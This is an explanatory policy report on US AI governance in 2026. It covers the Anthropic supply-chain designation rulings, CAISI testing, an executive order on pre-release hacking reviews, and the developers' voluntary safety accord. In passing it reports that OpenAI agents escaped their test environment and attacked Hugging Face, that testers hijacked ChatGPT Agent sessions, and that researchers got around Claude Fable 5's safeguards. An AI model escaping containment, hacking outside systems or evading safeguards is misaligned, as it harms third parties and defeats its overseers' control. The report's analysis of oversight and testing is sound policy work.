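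The department made formal designations under two laws. A designation under section 3252 can exclude a supplier from defense contracts, and one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 can potentially exclude it from all federal contracts, according to Lawfare. Both laws also allow limits on a supplier's role in other contractors' supply chains. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because challenges under the 2018 law go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received such a designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

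### Two courts, two results

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk.

Her decision relied heavily on the government's own behavior. The department had justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but it later backed away from that claim. The day after the designation became final, the official who had written its justification emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company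 as a saboteur.

Lin canceled the designation under section 3252 and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and barred agencies from carrying out the president's directive. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. In her view, the department was free to pick another supplier but could not cripple a critic's other business.

A month later the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform national security tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive.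 Anthropic argued that it could not shut Claude down remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggested to her that Congress had deceptive acts in mind rather than a supplier's open insistence on its contract terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

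Her reading seems closer to what people usually mean by a supply chain risk, though the majority can point to the law's broad wording.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin saw retaliation for criticism, while that court held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

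Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October.

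For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Contractors can still use Claude for their other customers, and civilian agencies can buy it.

The case shows that the government can use its purchasing power to put strong pressure on a developer even when the contract itself is small. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the government's wider measures threatened billions in revenue because so many companies do some defense work. An administration that cared more about safety could use the same pressure to demand outside testing. In this dispute, though, the government used it against a developer's own limits on its model. A later defense secretary could replace the "any lawful use" policy with another memo.

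### After the break-in

Congress has made the most visible federal response to the Hugging Face incident. In a letter dated September 9, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted an investigation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported that members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee had sent letters seeking answers. A Senate committee can subpoena documents and embarrass a company in public, but it can't fine the company or order it to change its tests.

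As of early December, no federal agency appears to have announced charges, a lawsuit or a penalty over the break-in, though one may be investigating confidentially. State officials have been more active in public. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Delaware issued a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), and California sued.

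Much of what the public knows about the agents' behavior comes from an investigation that OpenAI chose to allow. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove nonpublic information from their report. METR said the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

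METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a federal investigator with legal authority would not have to worry about being invited back. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. No federal body has a comparable duty for AI incidents.

The general laws apply mostly after someone has been harmed or misled. Export controls and purchasing terms can apply earlier, but only to foreign transfers or the government's own use. Before the July evaluation began, none of them required OpenAI to show that its test environment could contain the agents. They also don't require any developer to test a model before releasing it to the American public.

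## Federal model testing and technical guidance

CAISI has done most of the federal testing of frontier models before release, but it depends on the developers' consent. It can't demand a model, fine a developer that refuses to share one, or stop a release. Since August 2026 the government has had a second, largely secret scheme, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) judges how good a model is at hacking.

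### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes measurement standards and has almost no regulatory power. The institute made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The institute survived the revocation of Biden's AI order because the Commerce Department could keep it running without the order.

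Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. FedScoop noted that the new name dropped the word "safety" but that the center's job looked much the same. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying that companies would want somewhere to have a model checked, but that "we're not going to regulate it". The center also took on the new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This task is in some tension with testing, because a critical public report on an American model would give those governments an argument for regulating it.

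In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta still had no agreement in late June, when the White House was urging it to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google already did.

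The May announcement does not commit developers to share every model or to delay a release because of test results. Companies still have reasons to cooperate. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They could take control of the agent's session about half the time by combining the flaws with another attack. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Few companies would turn down free help of that kind, but it would be much harder to accept if the fix required a six-month delay instead of a quick patch.

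### What a test involves

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed. A normal chatbot may refuse to explain how to attack a power station whether or not it is able to, and testers need to find out what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards, or stole the weights and trained the refusals away. Experts from other agencies can join the testing, some of which happens in classified facilities. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased models.

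The public has seen few of these evaluations. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development and the strength of its safeguards. One of the most detailed recent reports is about a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so the testers could run it on their own rented chips without an agreement with the company.

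They used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They had committed to the set in advance, which prevented them from picking the tests on which a Chinese model did badly. Two of the nine used private questions that the developers were unlikely to have trained on. Some of the results:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
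|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, private questions) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from the scoring of school exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

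p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are higher by a factor of

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

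CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only about two months old. This gap is the best argument for having a government tester, because developers tend to choose flattering benchmarks, as DeepSeek did. CAISI also found that the model cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

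The report is limited as a safety test, though. It measures the model's capabilities, and hacking is the only one of the five fields directly relevant to a severe risk. The single score also rests on the assumption that ability is one quantity, so a model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else would get an unremarkable score. The report doesn't cover biological weapons or whether the model would deceive its operators, but CAISI may well examine these in its unpublished work on American models.

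The US center for AI safety has even stopped publishing its findings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that in August Congress began asking why.

### Money, directors and the White House

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized ten times CAISI's current funding. When Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, CIO Dive was already reporting concern about departures and proposed budget cuts at NIST.

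The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

Control has meanwhile been moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarizing a report in The Information, said that in about April Lutnick invited White House officials Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the planned move. By November, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, the center's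 staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Some people think this could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A warning about a dangerous model is also more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. Critics worry that the White House could change or play down findings to please the industry. That worry would be less serious if the center still published its reports, since outsiders could compare them with what officials said and notice if a conclusion had been softened.

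### NIST's guidance and how it gains force

NIST also writes guidance on managing the risks of AI. The main document is the AI Risk Management Framework. Congress ordered it in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST published it two years later. The framework divides the work into four functions. It advises companies to *govern* their AI work by making named people responsible for risks, *map* the ways a system could cause harm, *measure* those risks, and *manage* them by deciding which to fix and which to accept.

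NIST wrote the framework for organizations of every kind, and its advice is sensible for a hospital buying diagnostic software but much too general for a frontier developer. It recommends stopping development of a system that poses a catastrophic risk until the risk can be sufficiently managed. But it deliberately leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate, and doesn't specify which test results would indicate a catastrophic risk. Two developers could follow it carefully, get the same score on a biological weapons test, and make opposite decisions about release.

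Later documents are more specific. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies the framework to models that produce text and images. It lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. A draft on "dual-use foundation models", which the AI Safety Institute revised in January 2025, comes closest to guidance for frontier developers. It recommends that before training a model, they predict how people might misuse it, that they protect the weights from theft, and that they release the model only once they have the risk under control. But it focuses on misuse by people and gives much less guidance on models that act against their developer's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

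In July 2026, NIST also launched AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Scores on such data are harder to inflate because developers can't train on questions they have never seen.

Such guidance can become binding when another body adopts it. The clearest precedent is the Pentagon's requirement that contractors handling certain sensitive information follow a NIST cybersecurity standard by the end of 2017. A contractor that lies about complying can owe the government triple damages under the False Claims Act. An agency could write NIST's AI guidance into its contracts in the same way.

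Courts can also use guidance as evidence of what a careful company would do. If someone sued a developer for negligence, showing that it had followed NIST's advice would help the developer but wouldn't settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs didn't have working radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them.

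Some state laws refer to NIST directly. Texas's 2025 AI law can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially follows NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. California's frontier law requires large developers to explain how they use national standards. These laws give NIST's wording more weight than the agency may have intended. A vague standard is easy to comply with, so a company could gain legal protection without becoming much safer.

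The administration can change the guidance, too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Those topics have little to do with catastrophic risk, but a later administration could revise the parts that address it.

### The cancelled signing in May

In the spring of 2026, some officials publicly compared their plans for frontier models to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. The White House drafted an order on testing and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign it on May 21, but then called off the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft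 as something only "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, wanted. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft, and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Some in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days. The draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing, so the campaign mainly achieved a shorter review.

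### From benchmark to release

The signed order is Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its premise is that a model that is very good at finding flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, so defenders should get it first. The process has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
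2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with anyone else outside the company. The government has to protect the developer's trade secrets and keep the model secure.
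4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can check software flaws and coordinate patches.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners' head start can last. Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model on October 1 and the partners get it on October 31. If the partners then need six weeks to patch their systems, the public would get the model in mid-December. A developer planning its launch would have to allow for more than the month that news reports usually mention.

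The definition doesn't depend on training compute, so it could cover a fairly small model trained specifically for hacking but would exclude an enormous one that was poor at it. This makes the threshold a better measure of danger than 10^26 operations would be, at least for cyberattacks. But the developer has to ask for the designation, and if it never does, the order gives the NSA no way to obtain the model before release.

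Clause 3(c) provides that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only the powers that come from section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue on the basis of clause 3(c) if officials pressed it to wait for their approval or took 45 days over a review instead of 30.

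A president can revoke all of this as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

### The framework of August 2026

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary arrangements. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that, a few days before the deadline, major questions were still open, including how the review would work and whether it was really voluntary. On August 3, an official confirmed that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

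Most public information about the framework comes from the order itself and a few press reports. The framework covers the hacking ability of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CAISI has a role in it, although the order doesn't mention the center by name. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had disclosed neither the metrics nor the date on which companies would start using them. The framework document was still secret more than a month later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

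The administration doesn't appear to have published any results or a list of the models that have gone through the framework. Companies sometimes mention government testing when they release a model, but readers can't tell from these mentions which tests the government ran or whether the company changed anything in response.

Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which weaknesses the agency knows about. But these risks don't explain why the testing procedure should be secret too. CAISI's report on DeepSeek described a private benchmark in enough detail for readers to judge it, without revealing the tasks.

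Secrecy also affects competition. In September a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that large companies had seen it, while the preview had largely left out open-source developers. That omission seems strange, because review before release matters most for open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a problem after release, but a developer can't take back published weights.

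The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the tests. These centers already do classified work for the Defense Department and don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would take up part of a 30-day window, though the assessors could do much of their work on the benchmark before any model arrived. The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order doesn't define. Publishing criteria would cost very little and would make it harder to reward favored companies with early access.

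### Can a developer refuse?

TechTarget called the executive order "voluntary on paper". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned its clients in June that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become standards that everyone has to meet. Once most frontier developers submit their models, a company that stays out has to explain why to customers and perhaps later to a jury. Because the benchmark is classified, companies also cannot comment on it as they could on a proposed regulation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, found no penalty for refusing but thought that a company that refused might be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner.

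Stronger evidence than these predictions came on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone.

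Two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the export controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

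The sequence closely resembled the one in the order: a government review, then early access for defenders, then general release. But Anthropic had no choice, and clause 3(c) didn't help it because Commerce was acting under export law. Any developer that saw this has good reason to accept a 30-day review, even though the order makes it voluntary. One case doesn't prove that Commerce would punish a company simply for declining, since the department acted on a report of a specific weakness after Anthropic had released Fable 5. But a developer can't know in advance what will prompt Commerce to act, and guessing wrong would mean two or three weeks without its best product.

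Other critics think the scheme is far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". The order's threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or one that deceives its developers, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Because the access period is tied to release, the process doesn't require anyone to check how a company contains a model during its own experiments, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

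This criticism is right about the order but somewhat too strong about federal testing as a whole. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks generally, so its staff can test for biological and chemical risks if a developer lets them. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI, with $10 million a year and an acting director, does this for every major model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, wrote of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would use open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including content. Sanders wanted much more protection. The two complaints are compatible, because a company can face heavy pressure to hand over a model whose worst risks are never examined. Extending the classified tests to biological weapons would address Sanders's complaint but worsen the problem Thierer described, unless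 the government also published the procedure and gave developers a way to challenge a decision.

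## Voluntary commitments by the developers

Federal testing mostly takes place in the last weeks before a model's release. During the months when a company trains a model and uses it internally, federal officials rely largely on the company's promises. The biggest American developers have made such promises publicly since 2023, and in September 2026 six companies signed a new set at the White House.

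### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The first seven companies to make such promises were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023). In July 2023 they made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, guard their model weights and let outsiders report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated media, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study AI's harms to society, and build AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

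The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applies its promises about particular models only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover almost every major model today. If the frontier moves as new models are released, a company that always releases models slightly behind the best has promised very little about them.

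The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. No such federal regulations exist, so by their own terms the commitments still seem to apply. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* predicted that American legislation might take a long time, and said the commitments were vague about accountability, enforcement and timelines. Common Dreams quoted Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, as saying that voluntary commitments were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech".

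In May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries made more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. That last promise is strongly worded, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

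A safety framework is usually a set of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, decides which test results would indicate it, and states what protections it will require before proceeding. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires stronger protection against theft and misuse for a model that could substantially help someone with a basic science education make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had this capability. The protections cost money and sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists, and no law required them at the time.

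In 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had made the Seoul commitments. Some state laws now require large developers to publish a framework.

### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence began with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, one of the companies it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he started thinking about it at a state dinner for China's president, the week before the executives met President Trump for lunch on September 29. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that the idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at the dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, gathered support for it among the guests.

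Trump signed the agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. It has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Some news reports use its other title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Both companies train their own models, and both had made the 2023 and Seoul commitments. Microsoft also owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed.

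webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. It describes four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as the company wants, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They also have to keep models from hacking into or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".
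2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks have long used a similar arrangement, in which the staff who take risks, the staff who check them and the outside auditors all report separately. The Accord's arrangement would have addressed a problem at OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the Accord, an internal team with the same concerns could take them to a board committee as well as to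 the executives who wanted to move quickly.

The Accord also covers training, which the June executive order on testing does not. An agent that breaks out during an internal experiment would fall under the first layer even if the company never meant to release it.

### What the auditor would check

The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so the auditor does not have to consider whether the controls are good enough.

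Suppose a company has software that raises an alarm when an agent contacts an outside server, and a rule that staff must look at every alarm within three days. An auditor examines 200 alarms, finds that staff looked at all of them in time, and passes the company. But the attack on Hugging Face wound down within about a day, so under this rule it could have ended before anyone looked at the alarm. A good auditor would probably point this out, but the company could ignore the advice and still keep its promise.

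*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) identifies four choices that affect how useful an internal audit is: what the auditors examine, whether they are employees or outsiders, how often they work, and how much sensitive information they can see. The Accord calls for both employees and outsiders, and says in general terms what they should examine, but it sets no frequency or minimum access for either group. A company could invite an outside auditor for a week every two years and show it only written policies. The company also chooses the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as under the FRONTIER Act, but without a government license that the auditor could lose for being too lenient.

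The board committee may be less independent than it sounds. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace any director. The committee can still be useful, because directors have a reason to read its reports: shareholders may sue them if they ignore a written warning and the danger later materializes.

### "Should implement"

The companies agreed that they "should implement" the four layers. Statutes and contracts normally use "shall" or "must" for a duty, and a court would probably read "should" as a recommendation. Some news coverage obscured this by reporting that companies "must" put the layers in place. The last paragraph is firmer and can fairly be called a promise, since the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it.

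No one is responsible for enforcing the Accord, and there is no penalty for breaking it. The auditors and the board committee report inside the company, and the Accord does not require anyone to publish their findings or send them to the government. This is an odd omission, because the stated purpose of the four layers is to give confidence to customers and the public as well as the company. Customers who can't see an audit have to rely on the company's account of it.

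The Federal Trade Commission could treat a false public statement about an audit as deception, but a vague one would probably be safe.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps in some form, or had promised them before. OpenAI's board, for instance, has had a safety committee since 2024. The Accord probably changes practices most at companies that had taken the fewest of these steps.

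### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Trump said at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. The administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, has since taken on at least part of this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are three men who took up new posts in 2025: Emil Michael as the Pentagon's head of research, Scott Kupor as head of the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

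The Accord itself set no deadlines. The task force met the six companies in early December, and on December 3 the White House published the deadlines they had agreed on. The first two columns of the table below are based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
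| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must be ready |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict they must be |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting takes place |

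These dates are an improvement because they let anyone check whether the companies kept their word. If Meta or xAI cannot name its auditor by New Year's Day, it will have broken a specific promise, which is much easier to criticize than a failure to have "robust" controls.

The order of the dates is a little strange, though, because the auditors arrive a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards for their controls. In principle an auditor could help write those standards, but it would then be judging its own work. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different one.

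The task force can't fine a company that misses a deadline. It could complain in public, and its members belong to an administration that buys AI, controls exports and has shown that it will use both powers against a developer. So a company might fear the task force more than its formal authority justifies. But the White House hasn't said what it would do about a missed deadline, and this pressure depends on how much the president cares about the subject at the time.

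### How well companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments from 2023. Companies received credit only for what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent.

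The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 got zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

(16 × 17) ÷ 5 ≈ 54 percent

So even the companies that disclosed something about how they guard their weights earned only about half of the available credit.

The scores measure what companies disclose. A company that scored zero on protecting its weights may have had excellent security and decent reasons not to publish the details, while a company with a high score may not follow the practices it described. Wang and colleagues sensibly conclude that companies should report how they meet each commitment in a way that others can verify. The Accord, signed a year later, does not include such reporting.

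The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on eight companies from public documents and a questionnaire. The evidence covered 35 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. A panel of independent experts then graded each company in each area. Anthropic and OpenAI got an overall C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people.

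These grades are less reliable than they look, because they rest on the judgment of a few experts who were chosen by an organization with strong views and could not test anything inside the companies. Companies that answered the questionnaire could also earn credit that the others could not. But the index judges whether a company's safety work is good enough, which Wang and colleagues' rubric does not. That is why OpenAI can score 83 percent on the rubric for doing what it promised and still get a C+ on the index.

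Some developers have also fallen short of their commitments without being penalized. xAI had published only a draft framework by the Seoul deadline in February 2025 and did not finish it until August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

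### When a promise becomes expensive

Most of the promises so far, such as running a red team or publishing a report, cost little for a company that spends billions on computing. A promise to delay a valuable model is much harder to keep, and the history of Anthropic's framework shows why.

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. It removed that promise from its policy in February 2026. In Time magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it no longer made sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic is to publish regular reports on risk. It would still delay development if it both considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

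There is a reasonable argument for the change. If only the most careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Outsiders could also learn more from the risk reports than they did from the old policy. But the old promise mattered mainly because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. Under the new one, Anthropic can keep training a dangerous model if it believes a rival is level with it, which is likely to be true much of the time.

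OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its framework now allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Because each company's commitments now depend on what its rivals do, one reckless developer could lead several others to loosen their rules.

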